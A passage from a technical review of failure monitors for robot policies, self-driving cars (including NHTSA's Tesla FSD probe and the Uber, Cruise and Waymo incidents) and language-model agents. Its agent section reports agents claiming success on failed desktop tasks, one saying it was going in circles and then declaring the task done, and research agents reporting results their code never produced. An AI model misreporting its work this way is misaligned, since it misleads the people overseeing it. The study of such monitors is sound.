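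One reason for the modest gain is the labelling problem described earlier: *SAFE* treats even the normal part of a failed run as a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor to find the bad moments without anyone marking them. The training applies two rules:

1. The highest score in a failed run should be above the highest score in a successful run.
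2. In a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should be above the average before it.

The first rule lets the monitor learn which moment distinguishes the failure, and the second keeps the score high afterwards. In simulation, this training improved balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points over an otherwise identical monitor that labelled every moment of a failed run as a failure.

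Park and colleagues also tested it on a real xArm 6 controlled by π0.5, which succeeded in just over 60% of runs. The table gives balanced accuracy for two groups of tasks.

| Monitor | Cubes, seen tasks | Cubes, unseen tasks | Kitchen, seen tasks | Kitchen, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (activations) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| *SAFE* (simpler version) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
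| Hide-and-Seek | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

*SAFE* was almost perfect on the cube tasks it had trained on but much less accurate on new ones, while Hide-and-Seek lost little accuracy. These are the best hardware results for unseen tasks among the 2026 trials, but Park and his co-authors averaged them over lenient target false alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. An operator who could tolerate a false alarm in only one successful run in 20 would need a higher alarm threshold, and the monitor would miss more failures or detect them later.

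FailureSpot, by Ma and colleagues, first trains its monitor on automatic signals (disagreement between consecutive plans and the size of the planned movements). People then mark when failures begin, but only in the small share of runs about which the monitor is least certain. Ma and colleagues tested it in simulation on 500 runs of each of three policies, with seven of the ten tasks unseen. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs on the unseen tasks.

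| Policy | Automatic signals only | With some failures marked by people | *SAFE* (simpler version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| π0-FAST | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| OpenVLA | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The same automatic signals were useful for π0-FAST but misleading for π0, whose successful runs got higher failure scores than its failed ones. This is probably because the two policies tend to fail in different ways. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stayed consistent while it failed, whereas π0-FAST more often swung the arm about. OpenVLA often stopped moving, and even with human labels, the monitor did no better than chance on its whole runs.

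At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure. This is promising, but it does not guarantee an early warning in each run. If the alarm is five seconds early in one run and three seconds late in another, the average is one second early, but the robot in the second run may already have dropped the object. Because of the difference between policies, an engineer who updates a robot's policy also has to test its monitor again, even if the robot and its tasks stay the same.

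## Does it work in road vehicles?

A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres a second, so its monitor has to raise an alarm early. A false alarm can also be dangerous if it makes the car brake in front of other traffic. Researchers have built monitors that meet these demands fairly well in simulators and on recorded drives. The public record from real roads is less encouraging. It includes cars that failed to detect that their cameras were impaired, delayed braking in case the alarm was false, misjudged a collision, or sent requests for human help faster than people could answer them.

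### Recognising an unfamiliar road

SelfOracle monitors cars steered by a neural network. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested it on networks that had learned to stay in lane by copying a human driver. The researchers counted a failure when the car left the road or hit something, and measured how often SelfOracle predicted these failures. They did not judge each output because the right steering angle for a new image is generally unknown.

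SelfOracle relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The method has four steps:

1. The autoencoder practises on camera images from normal driving, so it learns to rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly.
2. For each image, the monitor calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
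3. The designers fit a standard statistical curve, the gamma distribution, to the errors from normal driving. They set a threshold that only a small share of normal images should exceed, such as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.
4. On the road, the monitor follows the error over time and warns of trouble when it rises above the threshold.

Some monitors reconstruct a single camera image, which tests only whether the input looks unusual. Others predict the current image from the preceding ones and compare the prediction with the actual image. Only the second kind checks an expectation, and that expectation is about the whole scene, not the effect of a particular steering command.

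Stocco and his co-authors ran 72 simulations in which they changed the time of day or added rain or snow, conditions that were absent from the steering networks' training data. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. On a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, it scored about twice as high as DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking input images.

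SelfOracle's longest warning was six seconds, which would usually be enough for a driver to take over. Suppose a driver at 60 mph takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels about 120 metres before it stops. It would cover that distance in 4.4 seconds at its original speed, so a 4.4-second warning is just long enough. But SelfOracle's average warning was shorter than six seconds, and the system missed nearly a quarter of the failures.

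The test conditions also suited the method, because rain, snow and darkness alter most of the image, whereas a pedestrian stepping into the road changes only a few pixels. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to conditions like those in training. If the steering network coped well with rain, SelfOracle's rain warnings would be false alarms.

Even in familiar conditions, a threshold that sounds strict can cause frequent false alarms. If the camera supplies ten images a second and the error exceeds the threshold on one normal image in 10,000, a false alarm will occur about every 17 minutes on average. Smoothing the error over time should make these alarms less frequent, and several high errors may count as one alarm, but few drivers would tolerate even one false alarm per hour.

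*DeepGuard* (2021) also used reconstruction error to predict inconsistent behaviour in driving systems. The newer robot-arm monitors described earlier avoid some of SelfOracle's weaknesses, since conformal prediction doesn't need a gamma distribution and compressed features can replace pixels. Detectors of unusual input still raise false alarms when the input is new but harmless.

### Counting only the errors that affect the car's plan

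Many driving systems forecast where other road users will go and then plan a path around them. These forecasts are often wrong because people are hard to predict, so a monitor that reported every error would be useless. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that reports an error only if the error makes the car's situation worse than expected.

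Suppose the software expects a nearby car to stay in its lane. If that car turns into the path of the automated vehicle, the monitor should raise an alarm. If it turns the other way, the forecast is equally wrong, but no alarm is needed because the road ahead is now clearer.

The monitor makes this distinction using a cost, a number that rises as the situation becomes less safe. For example, the cost might be higher when another vehicle is closer or when less time remains before a collision. The forecasting network supplies a range of possible movements for each road user. The monitor draws M of them at random, calculates the cost of each for the car's current plan, and ranks the costs from lowest to highest. It then waits to see what the road user does and calculates the actual cost. It raises an alarm if

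actual cost ≥ the predicted cost in position M − n

The designer chooses n. With 20 samples and n = 0, the actual cost must be at least as high as all 20 predicted costs. With n = 4, it must be at least as high as 16 of them.

Farid and his co-authors call an outcome an anomaly if its cost falls in the worst share p of everything the network considered possible. Twenty samples give only a rough picture of that range, so the monitor can make mistakes in both directions. The chance of a false alarm is at most

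Σ (from i = 0 to n) C(M, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(M − i)

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M. The sum is the probability that no more than n of the M samples fall in the worst share p. The chance of missing an anomaly is at most 1 minus this sum. The table gives both limits for 20 samples and p = 10%.

| Alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as | Chance of a false alarm, at most | Chance of a missed anomaly, at most |
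|---|---|---|
| All 20 predicted costs (n = 0) | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| 18 of the 20 (n = 2) | 67.7% | 32.3% |
| 16 of the 20 (n = 4) | 95.7% | 4.3% |

A designer can use these formulas without collecting any examples of failure, which is a considerable advantage for a car. But the two limits always add up to 100%, so the designer can get a strong guarantee about false alarms or missed anomalies, but not both. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis rather than the monitor, which had low rates of both errors in their experiments.

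The guarantees also concern the forecast, not the danger of a crash. Even if the forecasts were perfect, the actual outcome would sometimes be worse than every sample by chance. With 20 samples and n = 0, this would happen in one check out of 21. A car checking ten road users at every planning step would then average about one alarm every two steps. Drawing 999 samples would reduce the chance to one in 1,000 per check, or about one alarm every 100 steps.

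Farid and his co-authors tested the monitor on two collections of driving logs, nuScenes and nuPlan. They tested live monitoring on nuPlan, which can add simulated road users that react to the car. The monitor separated harmful forecasting errors from harmless ones better than any of the four alternatives, as measured by AUROC. One alternative raised an alarm whenever a collision was less than a set time away, and another whenever the other driver's worst possible behavior could cause a collision. The monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds because it reused forecasts the car needed anyway.

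Testing on these logs is closer to real traffic than testing in SelfOracle's simulator, but the monitor was not controlling a car on the road. The monitor also calculates the "actual" cost from the car's own sensor data, so a pedestrian the sensors have not detected adds nothing to the cost and does not trigger the monitor.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

A separate monitor can check whether the sensors are working well enough to rely on. Tesla has one for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver.

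The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doubts that this system works well enough. The agency began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The person who died was a pedestrian hit by a 2021 Model Y, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

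In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detection system either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The first is a missed failure and the second is a long detection delay, but they have nearly the same effect on the driver, because a driver at 60 mph who needs 4.4 seconds' warning gains almost nothing from an alert one second before a crash.

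Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. An expectation might have helped where FSD lost track of a vehicle. A car that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago should still be somewhere nearby, so the system could slow down if the car disappears, even if the image looks acceptable. Such a check would need to allow for cars that turn off or pass behind a lorry. It could not help with a vehicle that the cameras never detected, because the software would have no earlier detection on which to base an expectation.

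Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the analysis implies that the other six would have happened anyway. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. It was concerned about both the original and updated versions, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

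Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these crashes, because if the system recognised glare in time and the driver took over, there was probably no crash to report. With millions of cars on the road, a monitor that caught 99% of such cases could still miss nine. There were also probably more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

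### What the regulator has asked Tesla

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures that would show how well the monitor performs. Tesla later obtained more time to provide some of them.

| Information requested | What it would show | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from when fog, dust or glare first comes into view until the system recognises it | Detection delay | 12 August |
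| Time from recognition to the driver's alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages | How long the driver has to take over | 12 August |
| Correct alarms, false alarms and missed failures for two versions of the detector | Detection and false alarm rates | 12 August |
| Time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash | Whether a warning could have helped | 23 September |
| Changes made to reduce needless braking, and their side effects | Whether fewer false alarms led to more missed failures | 23 September |

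An accurate detector could still fail to help if drivers don't notice its alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A quieter alert does less harm when it is false, but a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a correct one. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

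Drivers also form their own expectations, partly from advertising. The letter asks Tesla whether 15 public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", match what FSD can do. A driver who believes this post has less reason to take over in fog when the system gives no alert.

Two other requests concern the sensors. In one, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. Radar would give the monitor a second source of information, so if it detected a vehicle that the cameras missed, the software could act on the mismatch. The other request concerns "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effects of glare. If so, it removes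 one cause of the problem, but the car would still need to detect fog and dust.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. The investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

### Uber: an alarm that had to wait

Three other incidents show what can go wrong after sensors detect a problem. Like the Tesla crashes, they became public because something failed, so they are evidence of how a design broke down but not of how often it works.

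On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 accident report. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

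Each change of class was a failed expectation, because a vehicle should not be reclassified as a bicycle. A monitor could have treated several changes in a few seconds as a sign that the software was failing to identify what was ahead, and slowed the car. The car needed about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 44 mph it travelled that distance in 1.4 seconds, so full braking two seconds before impact would have stopped it in time.

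The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second. Uber intended the delay to prevent sudden stops from false alarms, and to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision. The software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car, but only gradually. The operator had been looking away from the road, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

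When the one-second wait began, the car was travelling at about 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. Uber's engineers had to deal with false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for every phantom obstacle risks being hit from behind. But their solution applied the same delay to true and false alarms, and it depended on an operator who had no warning until the delay was over. Gentle braking during that second would have done little harm if the alarm had been false.

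### Cruise: a harmful fallback

A driverless taxi's response to a collision caused harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran into her. It detected the collision, then pulled over towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

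Cruise explained the error in a recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. It should have classified the impact as a frontal collision with a pedestrian and kept the car where it was. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

In the terms of the metacognitive loop, the taxi noted the anomaly but assessed it wrongly, so it responded by pulling over. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after many minor collisions, because a stationary car can cause a second crash, but it is dangerous when the software cannot locate the person the car hit. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian in front of it, so it could also have expected her to remain visible somewhere around the car. Her disappearance would then have been a reason to stay still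 until someone had checked.

### Waymo: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars treat a junction with unlit signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They sent so many requests that day that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in traffic that was already congested. Waymo suspended its service in the area and had its cars park.

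Suppose ten people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. At ten requests a minute, a car seldom waits long, but at 40 a minute the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an answer.

A needless request wastes only a few seconds when a single car makes it. The harm grows when many cars make requests at once, because each request lengthens the wait for all the others and a stationary car holds up everyone behind it. Tests on one vehicle at a time will not reveal this. Waymo adopted the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts.

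Some taxis also blocked other taxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. A first-come, first-served queue could leave the car at the front of the jam waiting behind requests from the cars it is blocking.

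Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about power cuts so that they can cross unlit junctions more decisively. An unlit signal is normally unexpected and worth checking, but a car should expect one in a district that has lost power, so a request to confirm it adds little. The change should shorten the queue for cars that need help with harder problems, such as how to respond to a police officer directing traffic. It will not help in other kinds of emergency, when hundreds of cars may again need the same few people at once.

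## Does it work for software agents built on language models?

Expectation checks can help software agents when ordinary code compares the expected and actual results. Agents built on language models respond well to explicit error messages, but they often accept a wrong result in the right format, and telling them to check their work has made little difference. Most monitors for these agents look for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and long runs, or for failures that engineers have seen before, and don't check expectations.

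### Clicks, commands and tool calls

A language-model agent reads its goal and the record of the run so far, picks an action and receives an observation, such as a function's output, the text a command prints or a new screenshot. *When to Intervene?* (2026) distinguishes tool-using agents, which call functions, from computer-use agents, which work through a mouse and keyboard.

An expectation check adds a step before and after an action. Before cancelling an order, for example, the agent states that the order's status should become "cancelled" and that the refund should equal the price. Afterwards it reads the order again and compares it with those expectations. Software agents have an advantage over robots because they can often read the result exactly.

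*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes Minitap, an Android phone agent with a check of this kind. When the agent types into a field, code reads the field back, compares it with the intended text and reports the result to the model that picks the next action. In 387 checks, the text matched 345 times and clearly differed 14 times. The agent went on to enter the right text after only 2 of those 14 mismatches. Removing the comparison lowered the success rate from 79.4% to 78.9%, a difference well within the range of chance, but the check found so few errors that it had little opportunity to help.

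### How agents react to planted errors

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool goes wrong. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call failed. Some failures came with an error message. In others, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

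| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout error | 91.6% |
| Message that the tool is unavailable | 91.2% |
| Error about an unknown parameter | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes reported a problem when the call had succeeded, so they reacted to wrong values only 32 percentage points more often than to correct ones. Another language model judged these reactions from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as missing it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also separates failures that come with an error signal from those that don't, and finds that this distinction accounts for almost all the variation in its results.

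In a second set of trials, Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. The trials directly tested asking an agent to do its own comparing, but they were limited. The agents did not have to write down a prediction before the call, and an agent that has already read a wrong value can easily decide that it expected something similar. The trials also covered only one wording and one model family, and none of the six models in the study was among the strongest available at the time.

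More reasoning didn't help either. Compared with similar models from the same family, the reasoning models detected failures 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered about equally often.

Agents can also ignore unexpected help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents discovered the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. Some may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use their environment to find information they already expect, and seldom revise their strategy when they find something else.

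### Letting ordinary code compare

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, give the comparison to a separate program. It checks each tool result against rules called contracts, which it derives from past normal runs. It keeps a rule only if the rule held in every example and there were enough examples to support it. The contracts cover relationships such as these:

- A value in the result repeats a value in the request, such as an order number.
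- A number, such as a price, is always positive.
- A status is one of a known set.
- Two numbers follow a fixed formula, such as a payment that equals the total price of the items.
- One date never comes before another.

These are true expectations because the rules exist before the call. If a result breaks a contract, the program passes it on with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the note.

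In tests on hard tasks with silent tool failures, four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with it. The detector flagged 79.6% of the faulty results and 1.39% of the normal ones. It raised false alarms in 14 of the 114 runs with no planted fault. The models completed 74 of those runs both with and without the monitor, although five tasks switched from failure to success and five switched the other way.

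The list of tools was the useful part of the note. With a warning that left out the list, the completion rate was no better than with no monitor, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 percentage points. A general caution that included the list did about as well as a precise description of the error, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points. As with the robots and classifiers discussed earlier, an alarm helped little unless the agent had a better action available.

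Detection was much weaker for faults that the contracts had not been designed for. Someone who had not seen the kinds of contract wrote faults based on real incidents, and the detector flagged about 46% of these faults. On one model, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. A contract can reject a negative price but cannot recognise a believable sentence that is false. The notes did not raise the completion rate on these tasks, where agents already finished about two-thirds of runs despite the fault.

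### CURA: signs that a run is going badly

Failed runs tend to be long and repetitive, so a monitor can use length and repetition to detect failure without a description of what each action should achieve. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 everyday desktop tasks from the OSWorld set.

The agent's own reports were unreliable in the other 71 runs. In 64 of them it finished by claiming success, in six it ran out of steps, and in one a content filter stopped it. The agent could declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that the task was done.

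CURA is a read-only monitor that takes six measurements at each step:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning includes phrases such as "not working"
- how unusual the step is, in duration and length for example, compared with steps in successful runs
- how far the new screen differs from a prediction
- how much text the agent produces
- how its visits are spread across different screens
- how new the current screen is

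It puts the measurements on a common scale, adds them up and feeds the total into a CUSUM, the running sum described earlier. Like several monitors of robot policies, it sets its threshold from successful runs alone. The method gives 95% confidence that, in similar conditions, the false alarm rate is below the chosen limit, which is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average.

| False alarms allowed | False alarms observed | Failures caught | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
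|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% setting, these rates amount to about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. About 61% of the runs that triggered an alarm failed, compared with 20% of all runs.

Much of CURA's ability to detect failures comes from measuring the agent's effort rather than checking expectations. In a stricter test on fresh successful runs, CURA caught 41% of failures at the 10% setting, while a CUSUM that used only the amount of text caught 34%. At the 5% setting, the CUSUM caught 27% and CURA caught 24%. The screen prediction is the closest CURA comes to an expectation check, and adding it significantly improved the ranking of whole runs. But the prediction ignores the action the agent has just taken, so it reflects how screens usually change in successful runs rather than what a particular click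 should do. Kumar and colleagues also asked a language model to look for violated expectations in single screenshots. It did no better than chance, perhaps because one image contains too little information about what has changed.

### What happened after CURA's alarms

Kumar and colleagues then reran 70 of the failed tasks, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, whenever the alarm went off. At the looser 20% setting, this happened in 38 reruns. Each time, the stronger model read the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then gave a short correction or ordered a new plan, up to twice per run. In all, 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model planned all 70 from the start, so the alarm matched that result with the stronger model used in just over half of the runs.

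The rescue figure probably overstates what the intervention contributed, because agents behave differently from run to run. Kumar and colleagues estimate that this variation could explain 13 of the successes in each group. The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 tasks that the agent had solved, and 8 of these failed when rerun with the supervisor. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305.

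The response to an alarm made a large difference. At a setting that gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs, stopping the agent at every alarm would have reduced the text it generated by 28%, but would also have cut the share of tasks it solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

### Monitors built from past traces

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn records of past runs into a small map of an agent's behaviour. The method sorts actions into types, such as searching, editing and running code, and records which types follow which. It produced maps of 7 to 43 states for twelve collections of runs. A monitor follows a new run through the map and raises an alarm if the agent spends too much of its time in loops.

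On runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, a monitor with a strict threshold caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. With a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. Flagging runs at random would be correct almost as often, because the agent failed on 84.3% of runs. In 1,000 runs, about 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. The looser threshold would catch 718 of the failures but also flag about 113 of the successes, or 72% of them. The strict threshold would catch only about 95 failures, but an operator could safely restart the agent after each alarm.

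A version with an added rule about how many different states the agent had visited gave mixed results across tasks. The failure rates below are calculated by dividing the reported precision by its ratio to the failure rate.

| Runs | Share that fail | Alarms that are right | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (fixing bugs) | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| Airline customer service | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
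| Retail customer service | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 16% | 16.0% | 100% |

Only the airline monitor did much better than random selection. On SWE-smith the monitor appears to have flagged every run, and on retail tasks its alarms were right slightly less often than random alarms would have been. Cho and colleagues report an F1 of 0.904 for SWE-agent, which is lower than the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored.

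Repetition is also linked to failure in some tasks but not others. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 against 25.3), but on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs contained more (9.9 against 6.4). This may be because a sensible search can involve going back to an earlier page.

In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposed a simpler monitor that hands a task to a person after repeated actions or a long delay. The agent succeeded in 75.8% of 512 runs without the monitor and 83.6% of 517 runs with it. But the monitor handed over only three tasks, and only one of those succeeded, so the handovers cannot explain the difference.

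### FIRE: rules drawn from past failures

Some failures happen the same way often enough for engineers to write a rule about them. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, describe an agent that wrote a working server, confirmed that it answered and ended its turn. The server then shut down along with the agent's session, so the final test found nothing running. Their rule for this case has three parts:

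1. It applies only to tasks whose description asks for a service that stays available.
2. It takes effect if the agent tries to finish without having started the server independently of its session and tested it with a separate command.
3. It tells the agent to do both.

The trigger is a familiar failure pattern, but the instruction leads the agent to check a real expectation, that a properly set up server should answer a later, separate request. Other rules have the agent compare a file with its original after making replacements, or search a log for a particular warning.

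Agarwal and Jain compared the rules with several alternatives on 14 tasks where the rules applied, with two attempts at each task. The table shows the number of successes and how often the agent took the step that the rule was meant to produce.

| What the agent received | Successes in 28 attempts | Intended step taken, in 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 11 | 11 |
| The specific rules | 17 | 22 |
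| A general review message at the same moments | 10 | 13 |
| An instruction to verify the work | 11 | 14 |
| An instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 | 12 |

The general messages hardly changed what the agent did, which fits Kraishan's result. The difference between the specific rules and the general review message was 25 percentage points, but the test had only 14 tasks, so the uncertainty is large (95% interval 7 to 46, p = 0.061). The tasks also came from the set Agarwal and Jain had used to develop the rules, and both founded the company that makes the software. On all 87 tasks in the wider test, the rules raised average success by 3.4 to 6.3 points in three models, but none of these gains was statistically clear.

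### Who should do the comparing?

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 attempts to carry out scientific research from first idea to final report and identified 45 kinds of failure. For example, an agent might report a result that its code did not produce or describe a method that it never ran. The researchers trace these failures to a missing metacognitive loop, meaning that the agents don't reliably check what they produced against what they found, revise it when it does not hold up, or question their approach. Every run ended with a stage in which the agent reviewed its own report, so it had an opportunity to check.

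The same failures appeared in all eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Fei and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the models. Their design cannot fully separate the effects of the model and the harness, because six of the eight combinations used the same harness and no model ran in more than one harness. They also did not test whether adding an outside loop would fix the problem.

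Their method of finding the failures suggests that an outside checker needs more than the record of the run. A language model that read only that record found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had marked. An agent that could also open the code, data and logs, and that followed a detailed checklist, found 80.7%. A checker that relies on the monitored agent's account may repeat that agent's mistakes.

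Using another language model as the checker is also expensive. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their contracts with a reviewer model that examined each tool call before it ran. The contracts raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points and added 7% to the cost. The reviewer raised the completion rate by 3.75 points, which could be due to chance, and made the runs about six times as expensive.

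These results favour having the agent state the expectation, since it usually knows what a particular action is for, and having ordinary code record the expectation and compare it with the result. The agent then cannot adjust its expectation after reading a wrong value. EMPIRIC's predicates work roughly this way on a robot, and Minitap's check does so for typed text. But Minitap corrected only 2 of its 14 mismatches, so the code may also need to suggest what to try next, as the list of tools did in *Outcome Monitors*.

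## Which failures does such a monitor miss?

A monitor misses a failure when its expectations and observations agree even though something is wrong. This can happen because the agent never formed the relevant expectation, or because one fault affects both the expectation and the observation. A monitor can also miss a failure that does produce a mismatch, if it classifies the mismatch as noise or detects it too late. Most of these problems can be partly fixed, but no monitor can avoid all of them without assumptions about how new conditions will differ from normal ones.

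### No relevant expectation

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot that grasps the wrong cup. Its sensors and motors work normally, so system health checks may raise no alarm. The robot needs a separate expectation about which cup it should be holding. Similarly, it can make every washing movement correctly and still leave the cup dirty.

Designers can search for missing expectations systematically. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, they ask what would happen if the system omitted each command, gave it in an unsafe situation, gave it at the wrong time or applied it for the wrong length of time. Asking about omitted commands might have exposed the danger to the satellite that turned its dish away from Earth. But the method can't guarantee that the designers' model of the system is complete.

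Combining different monitors also helps. In the Sentinel monitor, the consistency and progress checks together caught 18% more failures than either did alone. But a robot could still pass both checks while washing the wrong cup if its actions were consistent and the progress monitor had no information about which cup the user meant.

### A fault that the monitor shares

If the prediction and the observation depend on the same faulty sensor, they can agree and both be wrong. Shared training can have the same effect. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested safety monitors on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. On one slippery patch, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One monitor, ACoFi, compared two estimates of the car's safety, but both were learned from the same world model. ACoFi detected no problem for several steps after the car reached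 the patch, and the car crashed.

Separate programs can also share hardware. Gao and colleagues warn that a failure of memory, power or scheduling can disable a policy and its safeguard together.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. But if a shared weakness, such as relying on the same camera, makes both miss the same 3% of failures, about 3.5% get past both. Adding more monitors that use the same camera cannot bring the figure below 3%.

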